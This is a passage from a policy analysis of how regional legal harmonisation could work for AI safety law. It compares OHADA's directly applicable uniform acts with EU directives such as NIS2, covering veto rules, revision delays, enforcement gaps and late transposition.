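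In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that governments give too much weight to warnings that safety rules will slow AI companies down so much that investors and researchers will go elsewhere. Drawing on Bradford's work, he says Europe trails the United States in technology because of its shallow, fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policies and rigid labour markets, which relaxing AI rules would not fix.

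Abiri also doubts that China is an unregulated rival that developers should fear or could move to. It has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed its security. And he argues that good regulation can help companies. Britain's financial regulator ran a regulatory sandbox that cut the time to authorization by 40%, and companies that completed its tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

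Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the companies that get into a regulator's sandbox and complete it may be the ones investors would have backed anyway. Britain's financial sandbox also helped small companies enter a market, which is different from making a large developer test its models for dangerous capabilities. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do damage. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

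Abiri's point about capital markets explains why the industry grew up in America, but not where developers would put their next project. If two sites have equally good power, chips and finance, but only one is under a strict safety law, Abiri's structural factors favour neither. The law could then determine the choice, even if it had almost no effect on where the industry began. Neighbouring states are more likely than distant ones to be similar in power, chips and finance.

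Threats to leave can also weaken the law when no company moves. Abiri himself mentions that Britain delayed its AI bill partly because ministers feared it would scare off investment. In the two-state race, a government that wrongly expected to lose the developer would still have relaxed its rules. A common rule helps even if Abiri is right about the companies, because it lets a nervous government refuse concessions without worrying that its neighbours will undercut it. He would presumably prefer that governments stopped believing the threats, which would achieve the same thing without a treaty.

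### Where developers build their training sites

Most of the largest known training sites are in the United States, including xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, and the complex Meta has been building in rural Louisiana. China also has large sites, and the Gulf states have attracted some with cheap energy and state money.

Safety rules cannot explain how this pattern began, because American companies had built their lead in data centres before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and before any American state had a law on frontier models. Capital is a better explanation, since these sites cost billions of dollars and most of the companies that can raise that much are American. Companies then choose locations within the country partly for their energy supply. A site needs hundreds of megawatts quickly, and xAI brought gas turbines to its Memphis site because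 the local grid could not supply enough power in time.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept their headquarters in California after the state passed SB 53. This is only a rough test of whether safety law affects where developers locate, because SB 53 is a light disclosure law that is easy to comply with. The companies build their largest data centers elsewhere, but this gains them little under SB 53, because the law applies to developers regardless of where they train their models.

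Other kinds of law influence where companies train more. American export controls limit which countries can buy advanced chips, which gives the US government some control over training sites abroad. Privacy law also has some effect. Völkerrechtsblog argues that restrictions on moving personal data across borders make developers choose between training on less data and paying for training systems in several countries.

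### What a lenient West or Central African state could offer

Almost no state in West and Central Africa has a binding law on frontier models, but frontier developers have not gone there. This suggests that lenient regulation alone does very little to attract them.

If one of these states went further and promised a developer complete freedom from safety rules, a developer that moved its registration there would still face EU law in Europe and American law at home. It could not easily train there either. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an OHADA member, the dams at Inga, one of the world's best hydroelectric sites, now have a capacity of less than 2,000 megawatts. A training site that drew 900 megawatts would need about half of that, in a country where most people have no electricity. The developer would also need chips that the US government might not let it export, and lenders willing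 to finance a very expensive data center in a place with few comparable projects.

A developer might more plausibly use the state to test a medical or teaching system on the public before the system could satisfy a European regulator. A reseller might also strip the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, run it on rented servers and sell access to customers abroad. Völkerrechtsblog mentions this kind of indirect access but gives no cases. Reselling access needs little power or capital, so lax rules are more likely to attract small intermediaries than frontier developers. A regional rule that applied only to developers would not cover these intermediaries.

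Several changes could make lenient jurisdictions more attractive to developers. The most important would be a strict limit on training itself in the United States, Europe and China. A state with electricity, chips and no such limit could then host training that developers could not do at home, although the United States could still use export controls to prevent this. Cheaper training would reduce the electricity and money a host needs. Mutual recognition would also make leniency more valuable, because a certificate from a lenient regulator would open neighbouring countries' markets.

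These possibilities give the region a reason to agree on a minimum early. No government there yet has a developer to lose or an industry that would lobby against the rule. Holzinger and colleagues suggested that European governments may likewise have harmonized environmental policy before competition could start. But officials would be writing rules for companies they have never supervised, and if amending the agreement required unanimity, they might be unable to correct their mistakes by the time a developer arrived.

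## OHADA: uniform law that applies directly but needs unanimity to change

For almost three decades, OHADA's members have shared business laws that national parliaments cannot override. A single dissenting vote can block any change to these laws. The members' experience helps show whether one directly applicable text closes the gaps between states, and how much it slows the group down.

### From a draft to binding law

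OHADA's *Amended treaty on the harmonization of business law in Africa* (2008) sets out the procedure for preparing uniform acts. The Permanent Secretariat, OHADA's administrative office in Yaoundé, drafts the act and sends it to the member governments, which have ninety days to comment in writing. The secretariat can extend this by another ninety days. It then sends the draft and the comments to the Common Court of Justice and Arbitration, which has thirty days to give its opinion. The secretariat then completes the text and proposes it for the next meeting of the Council of Ministers.

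Under the ministers' unanimity rule, an act can pass without the support of every state. Two thirds of the states, or 12 of the 17, must be represented, and all those that vote must vote in favour. Abstaining does not block an act, and absences block it only if at least six states stay away. A government that dislikes a draft but doesn't want to be blamed for stopping it can let it pass, but the act will still bind that country.

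OHADA must publish the act within sixty days, and the usual ninety-day wait follows. The act then applies directly under Article 10, so OHADA avoids the trouble ECOWAS often has getting governments to carry out what they have adopted. Amendments follow the same route under Article 12. Under the original 1993 treaty, reprinted in OHADA's *Compilation of Treaties and Uniform Acts* (2016), only a member state could request an amendment. Since the 2008 revision, the secretariat can also request one if the ministers approve.

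The same words could still come to mean different things if 17 supreme courts interpreted them separately. To prevent this, the treaty sends final appeals to the common court in Abidjan. Either side can appeal there after national courts have heard the dispute and the first appeal. If the common court overturns the national decision, it decides the case itself instead of sending it back, and no member state may enforce a contrary judgment. The first issue of OHADA's newsletter (OHADA, 2026) puts the court's caseload at 400 to 500 appeals a year.

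This greatly reduces the differences between states, at least in disputes between private parties. But the court can correct a national interpretation only after someone has sued and appealed. No OHADA institution is responsible for inspecting companies for compliance.

### Thirteen to 25 years between versions

OHADA's ministers have revised all seven of the uniform acts that they adopted between 1997 and 2000.

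| Subject | First adopted | Revised | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commercial law | 1997 | 2010 | 13 |
| Security for loans | 1997 | 2010 | 13 |
| Company law | 1997 | 2014 | 17 |
| Insolvency | 1998 | 2015 | 17 |
| Accounting | 2000 | 2017 | 17 |
| Arbitration | 1999 | 2017 | 18 |
| Debt recovery | 1998 | 2023 | 25 |

The formal steps account for little of this delay. If everyone uses all the time allowed and the ministers meet as soon as the draft is ready, an amendment takes about nine months from first draft to entry into force. If the secretariat extends the comment period and the draft waits a full year for a meeting, the process takes about two years.

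A shortage of money and staff may explain more. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, began a project to support OHADA's reforms in 2007, and the ministers adopted the revised acts on commercial law and security for loans in December 2010. A second project started in 2012, and the new company and insolvency acts followed in 2014 and 2015. With outside support, OHADA could revise an act in roughly two to four years.

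Funding constraints have limited OHADA's effectiveness, according to Togo First's *OHADA member states reopen talks on sustainable funding in Lomé*, which covers a May 2026 meeting that was the first of its kind in nearly two decades. In July, the Council of Ministers urged members to pay their contributions on time (OHADA, 2026). The Council's recent sessions have dealt mostly with OHADA's own administration. In September 2025, the ministers adopted rules for their meetings and elected judges (OHADA, *Final Communiqué of the Fifty-Ninth Session of the Council of Ministers*, 2025), and OHADA (2026) called the February 2026 session "essentially budgetary". Neither the September 2025 nor the July 2026 communiqué mentions a new or revised uniform act.

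These dates do not show that vetoes are harmless. The secretariat has little reason to draft a change it expects one government to reject, so a veto can block changes that never reach a vote. The successful revisions also came in fields where most governments wanted roughly the same thing, a law that would attract investors and lenders.

Long gaps between revisions matter less in these fields than they would in AI. Lawyers could still use a 1997 company law in 2013, even if it lacked some useful new forms of company. But if OHADA had adopted a rule on AI models in 2010 and revised it after 13 years, the shortest gap in the table, it would have stayed the same from before the first large language models until after the release of ChatGPT.

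The delay continues after adoption because judges and lawyers have to learn the new text. OHADA's ministers adopted the revised debt recovery act in October 2023, and in May 2026 its officials were still teaching judges in Yaoundé what had changed.

### Two acts that never passed

The record of revisions leaves out drafts that never became law. In 2004 Marcel Fontaine, a Belgian law professor, wrote a preliminary draft of a uniform act on contracts at the request of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that promotes common rules of private law (Fontaine, 2004, *OHADA Uniform Act on Contract Law*). OHADA planned to base the act on UNIDROIT's principles for international commercial contracts but eventually abandoned the project (Monsenepwo, 2024, *The Unidroit Principles and the harmonization of contract law*).

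Contract law is harder to unify than, for example, arbitration law because it underlies almost every other kind of private law. A common act would have replaced rules that each country's lawyers and judges had used throughout their careers. Those rules come from different legal traditions, and Cameroon by itself has both French and English ones. Because the act failed, two companies in different member states can share the same company law while the contract between them falls under national laws that differ. OHADA has since begun work on common rules for deciding which country's law applies to a cross-border dispute, which would manage the differences without removing them.

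The draft on labour law has been stuck for longer. Labour law has been on the treaty's list of subjects since 1993, so the ministers did not have to add it. OHADA produced an *Avant-projet d'Acte uniforme relatif au Droit du Travail* (2006) and then another version, the *Projet d'Acte uniforme relatif au droit du travail* (2010), but it still has no uniform act on labour. *Regionalisation of Labour Law in Africa* gives three reasons for the difficulties: all 17 states had to agree, the act would bind everyone instead of merely guiding national legislators, and governments regard labour law as politically sensitive even where it has little practical effect.

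This is a worrying precedent for AI safety. Most of OHADA's successful acts make it easier to do business, so governments could expect investment in return for giving up their own rules. Labour law mainly protects workers from their employers, and it imposes costs on those employers. AI safety law has a similar purpose, and governments also treat AI as politically sensitive. One stalled draft is thin evidence, but it is the closest comparison OHADA offers.

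These failures at least left national laws in force. Members with strong worker protections kept them, and any parliament could still improve its labour code. An outdated uniform act could have prevented such improvements.

### Offences without penalties

Even a uniform act that passes can leave a large gap in enforcement. To protect sovereignty, Article 5 of the treaty lets uniform acts define crimes but leaves the penalties to each state, so a crime can take effect in all 17 states on the same day and be punishable in only a few of them.

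Moukala-Moukoko, in *L'état de l'application du droit pénal des affaires OHADA dans les États-parties*, explains that this gap prevents prosecutions because, under a basic principle of criminal law, courts cannot punish someone unless the law has set both the offence and the penalty in advance. For example, the uniform act on companies makes it an offence in every member state for a company's founder to falsely certify that investors have paid for their shares, but a judge in a state with no penalty law cannot sentence the founder for it. Prosecutors would have to find a national offence, such as ordinary fraud, that covers the same conduct.

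States were slow to pass laws setting penalties. Senegal set penalties for company offences in 1998, Cameroon passed a broader law in 2003, and the Central African Republic included penalties in its criminal code in 2010. About two decades after the 1993 treaty, Moukala-Moukoko, a senior prosecutor in the Republic of the Congo, counted only those three states.

The list grew faster after that. In *OHADA Criminal law* (2017), Dorothé Sossa, then OHADA's Permanent Secretary, named nine states. These were the first three plus Benin, the Republic of the Congo, Gabon, Guinea, Niger and Chad, the last two of which had acted earlier that year. He urged the others to follow and pointed them to a model law. Côte d'Ivoire passed its own law that November, according to a reader's comment on *Droit pénal OHADA*, the French version of his notice. That would make ten of the 17 states twenty years after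 the first uniform acts, though some of the other seven may have legislated since.

The penalties also differ from state to state. Moukala-Moukoko gives these ranges for false statements about share payments, with fines in CFA francs (about 656 to the euro).

| State | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 1 to 5 years | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Cameroon | 3 months to 3 years | 500,000 to 5 million |
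| Central African Republic | 1 to 5 years | 1 million to 5 million |

He thinks the three countries' penalties are similar enough for OHADA to harmonize them too. But some of the national laws have gaps. Cameroon's law sets no penalty for failing to register a business as required, an offence the Central African Republic punishes with up to two years in prison.

Dishonest founders benefit most from this, because they can register in a state that has the same law on paper but cannot punish them for breaking it. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage within a uniform law. There is little evidence of how many founders choose a state for this reason, and honest businesses would hardly notice the difference.

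The common court cannot close the gap, because the treaty bars it from hearing final appeals against decisions on criminal sanctions. In December 2015 the court declined to review a case in which a national court had sentenced a defendant to prison, even though the case raised questions about a uniform act (CCJA 2015). So national courts may also disagree about what the offences mean, with no court above them to settle the disagreement.

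Revising an act can create new gaps. When the ministers rewrote the commercial and secured-lending acts in 2010, they moved several offences to new articles. A national penalty law that identifies offences by their old article numbers may need an amendment before prosecutors can safely rely on it. Moukala-Moukoko described the whole situation as an impasse and saw national sovereignty as the main obstacle to ending it.

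### Reforms that needed a government office

Uniform acts depend on national governments for more than criminal penalties. IFC and OHADA's *An Impact Assessment of OHADA Reforms* (2018) compares four revised acts and finds that some parts took effect at once while others barely worked.

The revised act on security for loans was among the quickest to work. It let borrowers offer new kinds of collateral, such as future assets, and let lenders take over pledged property without going to court. These changes needed no national legislation, and banks in the countries the evaluators studied were soon using them.

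A new legal status for very small businesses, the *entreprenant*, had the opposite result. The 2010 commercial act created it, but each state had to supply the tax and social security benefits that would make it attractive. The evaluators found little or no effect in any of the nine countries they visited. Only Benin, which had dedicated support from the World Bank Group, reported significant use of the status.

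The same act provided for computerized business registers in every state. Six years after it took effect, eleven states still kept theirs entirely on paper. Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal had computerized theirs, but with software they developed themselves instead of waiting for OHADA's.

Sometimes the ministers let states set different rules within the uniform act. The 2014 company act required a small limited company to have at least 1 million CFA francs in capital, or about €1,500, unless national law provided otherwise. By mid-2017, thirteen states had used this option, all of them to lower the minimum. Togo set it at 100,000 francs, while Côte d'Ivoire required little more than 5,000 francs from each shareholder. Such clauses make unanimous agreement easier, but they also bring back some of the variation the act was meant to remove.

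AI safety law resembles the *entreprenant* status and the registers more than the new rules on collateral. A lender has its own money at stake, so it will use a new legal right without any official telling it to. Nobody has the same incentive to check a foreign developer's safety tests, so a government office has to do it. A uniform act can require each state to set up such an office, but the state still has to hire the staff.

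### What the $3.8 billion measures

Supporters of OHADA can cite an assessment in which IFC and OHADA credit the revised act on security for loans with an extra $3.82 billion of lending to private borrowers in seven countries between 2011 and 2015.

The evaluators had no similar group of countries to compare with OHADA as a whole, so they studied each member separately. For Senegal, for example, they combined several countries outside OHADA into a "synthetic Senegal", weighting each country so that the mixture closely matched Senegal's lending and economic structure from 1995 to 2010. If lending in the real Senegal rose above lending in the synthetic one after the act took effect in 2011, they attributed the difference to the act. Ten of the 17 members had good enough data and a close enough match.

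The estimated gain was largest in Senegal, at $1.1 billion, followed by Burkina Faso, Togo, Mali and Cameroon. The Central African Republic and Comoros gained about $30 million each. The results for Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Gabon were inconclusive. All ten countries received the same text on the same day, so the differences must come from something other than its wording.

The total also overstates the extra credit, because the evaluators added up the gaps for five years. This kind of statistic measures the loans outstanding at a given time, so a loan that lasted five years could count five times. In Burkina Faso, the gap grew from $9 million in 2011 to $357 million in 2015, and the five-year sum was $894 million. The combined gap for all seven countries in 2015 was about $1.2 billion, which is probably a better measure of how much extra credit the act had produced by then.

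The publishers also had a stake in the findings. IFC had supported the reforms under study, and it published the assessment jointly with OHADA's secretariat. The French government paid for both the support programme and its evaluation. But two outside consultancies, ECOPA and Economisti Associati, carried out the assessment, and they reported failures such as the *entreprenant* status.

More fundamentally, the assessment cannot separate the effect of uniformity from the effect of a better law. OHADA's members had shared a uniform act on security for loans since 1997. The 2011 reform changed the content of that act, so the study compares an old uniform law with a new one. The evaluators also removed countries from the comparison group if they had made similar improvements to their credit laws during the period. This was reasonable, since including those countries would have hidden the effect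 of the reform. But a comparison with them could have shown whether a state acting alone would have gained as much.

OHADA may still have helped some of its smaller or poorer members, which might never have written a modern law on collateral by themselves. The common procedure gave them one without 17 separate drafting projects. This pooled-capacity argument, applied here to legislation, is plausible, but the assessment does not test it.

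*L'impact du droit OHADA sur le droit national congolais des affaires* (2024) is less positive. It finds that the Democratic Republic of the Congo still lacks the development that membership was supposed to bring and that investors do not seem convinced that their legal position there is secure. The 2018 assessment could not estimate the effect on lending there because data were missing. The Congolese economy has many problems that no business law could solve, so its weak results are little evidence for or against uniform law.

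### What would carry over to AI

No uniform act covers AI safety, and AI is not among the subjects listed in the treaty. Under Article 2, the ministers could add it by a unanimous vote. They would then need a second unanimous vote to adopt the act, so a reluctant government would have two chances to stop it. The new subject must also fit the treaty's purpose of harmonizing business law. A rule on what companies must do before selling an AI model could probably qualify, but a rule on how governments use AI would be harder to justify.

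OHADA has shown some interest in AI but has not started to regulate it. Its current act on general commercial law, from 2010, has no provisions on AI. In October 2025 its training school for judges and lawyers organized an online conference on AI and Africa for lawyers, political scientists, economists and sociologists. In OHADA's 2026 newsletter, the Permanent Secretary, Mayatta Ndiaye Mbaye, discussed electronic registers, online platforms and new ways of making contracts, but did not mention AI.

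If the ministers did adopt an AI act, OHADA's procedure could make the same duties binding within months on everyone selling AI models in 17 countries with more than 350 million people. More countries could join, since OHADA is open to every member of the African Union and Burundi has completed a feasibility study on joining, but each new member would add another possible veto.

Penalties would be the act's weak point, because the treaty leaves criminal sanctions to the member states. If the act made it a crime to release an untested model, some states might take years to set a punishment. Drafters could reduce this problem by relying on civil law, for instance by making developers pay for harm caused by models they had not tested. The act could set that liability itself, and the common court can hear final appeals in civil cases. However, compensation comes only after the harm, and a victim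 may struggle to prove which model caused it or to collect money from a company abroad.

The members might also be able to update technical details faster. Article 4 of the treaty lets the ministers adopt, by an absolute majority, rules for implementing the treaty and their decisions. An AI act could leave its list of approved tests to such rules, so that nine of the 17 states could update the list. But Article 12 requires unanimity to amend a uniform act, so a state that opposed a stricter test could ask the common court to rule that the majority had amended the act without that state's consent.

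## EU directives: common goals written into 27 national laws

OHADA's uniform acts have the same wording in every member state. An EU directive sets only the result that national laws must achieve, so directives show how much of a common rule survives when 27 governments each write their own version. A government can pass its version late, get it wrong, or make it stricter than the EU asked. The closest match to AI safety is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that France had not written into national law two years after the deadline.

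### From adoption to a fine

In most fields the European Commission proposes a directive, and the European Parliament and a council of national ministers adopt it. The ministers usually decide by qualified majority, so a country may have to write a directive into its law even though its government voted against it. Each country must pass its national law by the deadline, notify the Commission, and explain which national provisions carry out which parts of the directive.

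If a government misses the deadline, the Commission sends a letter of formal notice, which gives it two months to reply. The Commission can then issue a reasoned opinion, which explains how the state has broken EU law and gives it a last chance to comply. After that, the Commission can refer the state to the Court of Justice. If the state has not notified the Commission of laws transposing the directive, the Commission can ask for fines at this first referral, usually a lump sum plus a daily penalty. The Court cannot exceed the amount the Commission proposes. For most other breaches, the Commission must first win a judgment, and can return to the Court to ask for fines only if the state ignores it.

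Two thirds of cases end after the first letter, and about 95% end before the Commission goes to court, according to the European Commission's April 2026 policy paper, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*. Governments had 36 directives to transpose in 2025, which across 27 states makes at most 972 transpositions. The Commission opened 370 cases over missed deadlines that year, equal to at least 38% of that total. Infringement cases of all kinds that closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average. The Commission now plans to send a reasoned opinion within six months of the first letter if a state has notified nothing, and to ask the Court for larger fines.

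States rarely pay these fines. Governments generally pass the missing law while the case is under way, and the Commission then drops the case, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. Spain is an exception. The Court ordered it to pay €15 million plus €89,000 a day, according to a headline listed by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre. The daily penalty adds up to about €32 million a year, a small sum for a government of Spain's size. In the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026), members criticized the Commission for being reluctant to go to court even over clear and persistent breaches.

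Any fine also falls on the government, and therefore on taxpayers, rather than on the companies the directive was meant to regulate. Those companies owe no duties under the directive until their state transposes it, so a late government gives them extra time.

### Why a deficit of 1.1% can hide a large gap

The European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard tracks how well member states transpose the directives behind the EU's common market into national law. The latest edition uses data from December 2025.

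| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition deficit | 1.1% | Directives past their deadline that states have not fully notified |
| Conformity deficit | 1.1% | Directives that states appear to have transposed wrongly |
| Average delay | 9.7 months | How overdue the missing directives are |
| Length of proceedings | 15.2 months | How long cases over late transposition last before any referral to the Court |

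The transposition deficit had risen from 0.8% a year earlier, and only 13 states met the EU's target of 1%. Even a low deficit can hide widespread failure to transpose a new directive, because it is an average over 1,022 directives, many of them decades old. The 27 states should have completed 27,594 transpositions, and 316 were missing. If every state ignored the same new directive, that would add only 27 missing transpositions and raise the deficit by about 0.1 percentage points. The deficit also gives a directive on food labels the same weight as one on power grids.

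The deficit is far higher for new directives. For the seven whose deadlines fell in the last three months of the period, it was 61.9%, or 117 missing transpositions out of 189. Those 117 made up more than a third of the whole backlog. The gaps also cluster by subject. Seven of the 15 energy directives were untransposed in at least one state, compared with 51 of the 1,022 directives overall. For AI safety, the deficit for new directives matters more than the overall average, because any AI directive would be new and might be out of date by the time its deficit fell to the average.

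The average delay can improve while the backlog gets worse. A state with two directives 18 months overdue has an average delay of 18 months. If it also had two that were 2 months overdue, its average would be 10 months, though its backlog would be twice as large. Something similar happened in 2025, when the average delay fell from 11.9 months to 9.7, partly because states cleared old cases and partly because they had just missed many new deadlines. The addition of 257 new cases also lowered the average length of proceedings, which still exceeded the Commission's 12-month target.

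The conformity deficit is the least certain of the four figures. It depends on the cases the Commission has opened for wrong transposition, of which 291 were running, but only the Court can make a final ruling on whether a state transposed a directive wrongly. The Commission opened 92 such cases in the latest period, up from 40 in the one before, so the deficit may have risen partly because officials looked harder. Even a perfect score would mean only that national laws had the right wording, not that inspectors had visited any companies.

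### NIS2: four states in court after 20 months

NIS2 replaced a 2016 cybersecurity directive that covered fewer sectors and that states had applied unevenly. NIS2 covers 18 critical sectors, including hospitals, energy, transport and public administration. Organizations in these sectors must manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report generally a month later. For the most important organizations, states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

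Those duties closely resemble the ones in frontier AI laws, but they apply to very different organizations. NIS2 covers an estimated 160,000 organizations, most of which cannot leave the country they serve, while an AI safety law would mainly concern a few foreign developers. Cybersecurity is also an older field with better-established methods. NIS2 should therefore have been easier to transpose than an AI safety directive would be.

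Governments had until 17 October 2024 to pass their NIS2 laws. Six weeks later, the European Commission announced letters of formal notice to every member state except Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania (*The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2*, 2024). The following May, its list still had 19 states (*Commission calls on 19 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive*). The law firm Goodwin's *Navigating NIS2* (2025) counted 14 states that had finished one year after the deadline. Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026) found that five still had no law in March 2026, and the Commission referred four states to the Court that July (*July infringements package*, 2026).

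| Date | States without a complete law | Step by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 23 | Letters of formal notice |
| May 2025 | 19 | Reasoned opinions |
| October 2025 | 13 | |
| March 2026 | 5 | |
| July 2026 | 4 | Referral to the Court |

The four were Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026, five weeks after the referral, and Ireland's government expected to finish by the end of the year. Spain's government presented a preliminary draft in January 2025, but the *NIS2 Enforcement Tracker 2026* (2026) from Legiscope, a compliance software company, found no enacted law as of late September.

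France is the closest example of an unrelated dispute holding up a safety law. Its Senate passed the NIS2 bill in March 2025, but the National Assembly kept postponing its debate. Boero (2026), in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France*, attributes the October postponement to a disagreement over encryption as well as a crowded agenda. The Assembly passed the bill on 17 November (LCP, *Cybersécurité*, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text. Organizations will then comply in stages, with a target of the end of 2028 (Musset, *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*, 2026).

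The EU adopted NIS2 in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly four years later, after several generations of AI models, one of the EU's largest members still had no national law implementing it.

### What companies faced in the meantime

A courier company with subsidiaries in Belgium and Spain had to follow the new rules in Belgium from October 2024 but not in Spain. Spain's older cybersecurity and privacy laws still applied, but the cybersecurity laws covered fewer kinds of business than the new rules.

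Companies that had to comply in several countries complained mostly about the differences between national laws. DLA Piper's *EU NIS2 update* (2026) lists fragmented supervision of cross-border companies and burdensome or duplicated reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* describes legal uncertainty and disproportionate compliance costs. Both law firms sell advice on such problems, but the Commission has acknowledged them too.

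There is no comparable evidence that companies exploited the gaps by moving to a late state. Moving would have made no sense for most organizations, since a hospital has to stay near its patients and a new data centre takes longer to build than the advantage was likely to last. It would have been easier for a company already in a late state to postpone its spending on security. That would leave hardly any public trace, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it did not happen.

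Cloud providers were best placed to benefit from the delay. NIS2 puts them under the jurisdiction of the EU state where they have their main establishment, much as the GDPR gives companies a lead authority. A provider with its main establishment in Ireland therefore answered to a state that had not transposed the directive, even for services it sold in Belgium. Many American technology companies had chosen Ireland long before NIS2, so their choice was not a response to the delay. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if a regional directive used a main-establishment rule and the developer's host state was slow to legislate.

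States with a law may not have been much stricter in practice. Legiscope compared six countries and could not independently confirm any NIS2 fines against companies. It warns that there may still have been some, and regulators often give companies time to adjust to a new law. But if a state with a law, such as Belgium, does not enforce it, a company gains little from being in a state without one, such as Spain.

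### Which governments transpose late

In *Complying with Europe* (2005), the political scientist Gerda Falkner and three colleagues followed six EU labour directives through the 15 states that were then members. They tested whether states transpose late when a directive would force large changes to their existing law, and whether delay depends on how many politicians or institutions can block the national bill. Neither of these common explanations accounted for the results across all the countries.

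The researchers found that the causes of delay differed between groups of countries. Governments in Denmark, Finland and Sweden usually treated an EU deadline as binding even when they disliked the directive. In Germany and Britain, transposition depended on whether the directive suited the government and powerful interest groups. In France, Greece and Portugal, officials often did nothing until the Commission opened a case.

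Recent figures fit this grouping only loosely. In December 2025, Denmark had 5 directives outstanding, Finland 6 and Sweden 9, all below the average of about 12, while Portugal had 20. But France, with 11, and Greece, with 10, were also slightly below average. In May 2025, the three Nordic states were still on the Commission's list for NIS2, while Greece had already been removed from it. A country's general habits may therefore not predict well how it handles a long and technical law.

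The European Parliament's resolution offers explanations that fit such laws better, though it is a political statement and did not test them. It cites complex and ambiguous drafting, and federal systems in which several levels of government must legislate. It also says that many EU laws refer to technical standards that are still in draft when the law passes, so national officials have to transpose the law before the standards are finished. According to The Record, officials have said that a lack of legal clarity contributed to the NIS2 delays.

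An AI safety directive would probably have the same trouble with unfinished standards, because experts still disagree about how to test models for dangerous capabilities. A directive that required only "appropriate" tests would be quicker to transpose, but each state could interpret that word as it liked.

Falkner and her colleagues studied labour law, which, like AI safety law, protects people at some cost to companies. Their findings suggest that more pressure from the Commission would help where officials neglect directives, but would help less where a government objects to the content. A government that was outvoted on a directive can still delay the national law or weaken it.

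### Gold-plating

States can also go further than a directive requires, a practice its critics call gold-plating. The Commission's April 2026 paper defines this as widening the scope of an EU law, adding stricter rules, or creating more burdensome procedures than the law requires. In the earlier example of five states with a common minimum of 4, X, Y and Z gold-plate by keeping their rules at 6, 7 and 9.

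The Commission objects to states adding their own requirements to directives mainly because of the cost. A company that sells in all 27 countries may have to meet 27 sets of extra requirements, which undoes much of the benefit of a common market. Companies may also blame the EU for burdens that their own governments added. The Commission wants to use regulations more often instead of directives, with rules complete enough to leave states little room for additions.

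Supporters of stricter national rules see the same additions as protection. Dutch law limits workers' exposure to asbestos to 0.002 fibres per cubic centimetre of air. A recent EU directive cut the European limit from 0.1 to 0.01, still five times the Dutch limit. If the EU limit had been a ceiling, Dutch workers would have been much less safe. Yet in July 2026 the Netherlands received a reasoned opinion for not notifying its full transposition of that directive. A state can therefore count as late on the Scoreboard even when its law is stricter than the EU's on the most important protection.

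The Commission accepts that the EU treaties let states set stricter rules in certain fields, but it lacks good data on how often they do. Governments can record stricter national rules in a shared database when they notify a transposition, but the Commission says they do not use this option. Some civil society groups see the April paper as part of a wider push for deregulation. Their complaints in Civic Space Watch's *EU* are more about exemptions from public consultation and impact assessment than about gold-plating, but they reflect the same fear that simpler rules will be weaker. The European Parliament also insisted that simplification must not become deregulation.

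Part of the disagreement arises because "gold-plating", as the Commission defines it, covers both duplicate paperwork and extra safety tests. If five states each make a developer report the same incident on a different form, the developer does five times the paperwork without making anyone safer. If one state requires an outside laboratory to test the model, the laboratory may find a danger that the developer missed. A region could ban the first kind of gold-plating and allow the second by setting a single reporting form for everyone while leaving states free to require more tests.

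NIS2 is a minimum directive, but it lets the Commission write detailed rules on how organizations must manage their risks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in January to amend NIS2, would turn those rules into maximum harmonization, so states could not add their own security measures where the Commission had acted. The Commission also considered relying on its existing powers and on guidelines, according to one of its background documents. That would have left more room for national additions.

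The proposal would also clarify which organizations NIS2 covers and give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a role in helping states supervise companies that work in several countries. Companies could use one certificate to help prove that they comply. These changes would address many complaints about fragmentation. But the ceiling would have the weakness Romano identified in the Basel rules. If the Commission's list omitted an important precaution, no state could require it until the Commission changed the list.

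The amendment is also a directive, so after the EU adopts it, 27 governments will have to write it into national law. Spain might still be writing its first NIS2 law when it has to start on the changes.

### From the data protection directive to the GDPR

The EU eventually stopped using a directive as its main data protection law. It had adopted one in 1995 and given member states three years to write it into national law. The Commission took France, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands to court for missing the deadline, and France did not finish until 2004. By then the national laws differed in what companies had to tell regulators and in how severely regulators could punish them. For example, Britain's regulator could never fine a company more than £500,000.

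The GDPR, which replaced the directive, states in its preamble that the directive had not prevented fragmentation or legal uncertainty. The GDPR is an EU regulation, so it applied in every member state from 25 May 2018.

The EU adopted a directive on police use of personal data on the same day as the GDPR, and states had to transpose it by May 2018, the month the GDPR began to apply. Spain had still not done so in February 2021, when the Court imposed the €15 million fine and the daily penalty. For almost three years, people in Spain had the new rights against companies but lacked some of those against the police. The two laws cover different subjects, so their legal form may not be the only reason for the difference, but Spain could not have delayed the GDPR in the same way.

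The regulation also made enforcement stricter in countries that had weak penalties, by letting every national regulator fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The old British maximum was far lower.

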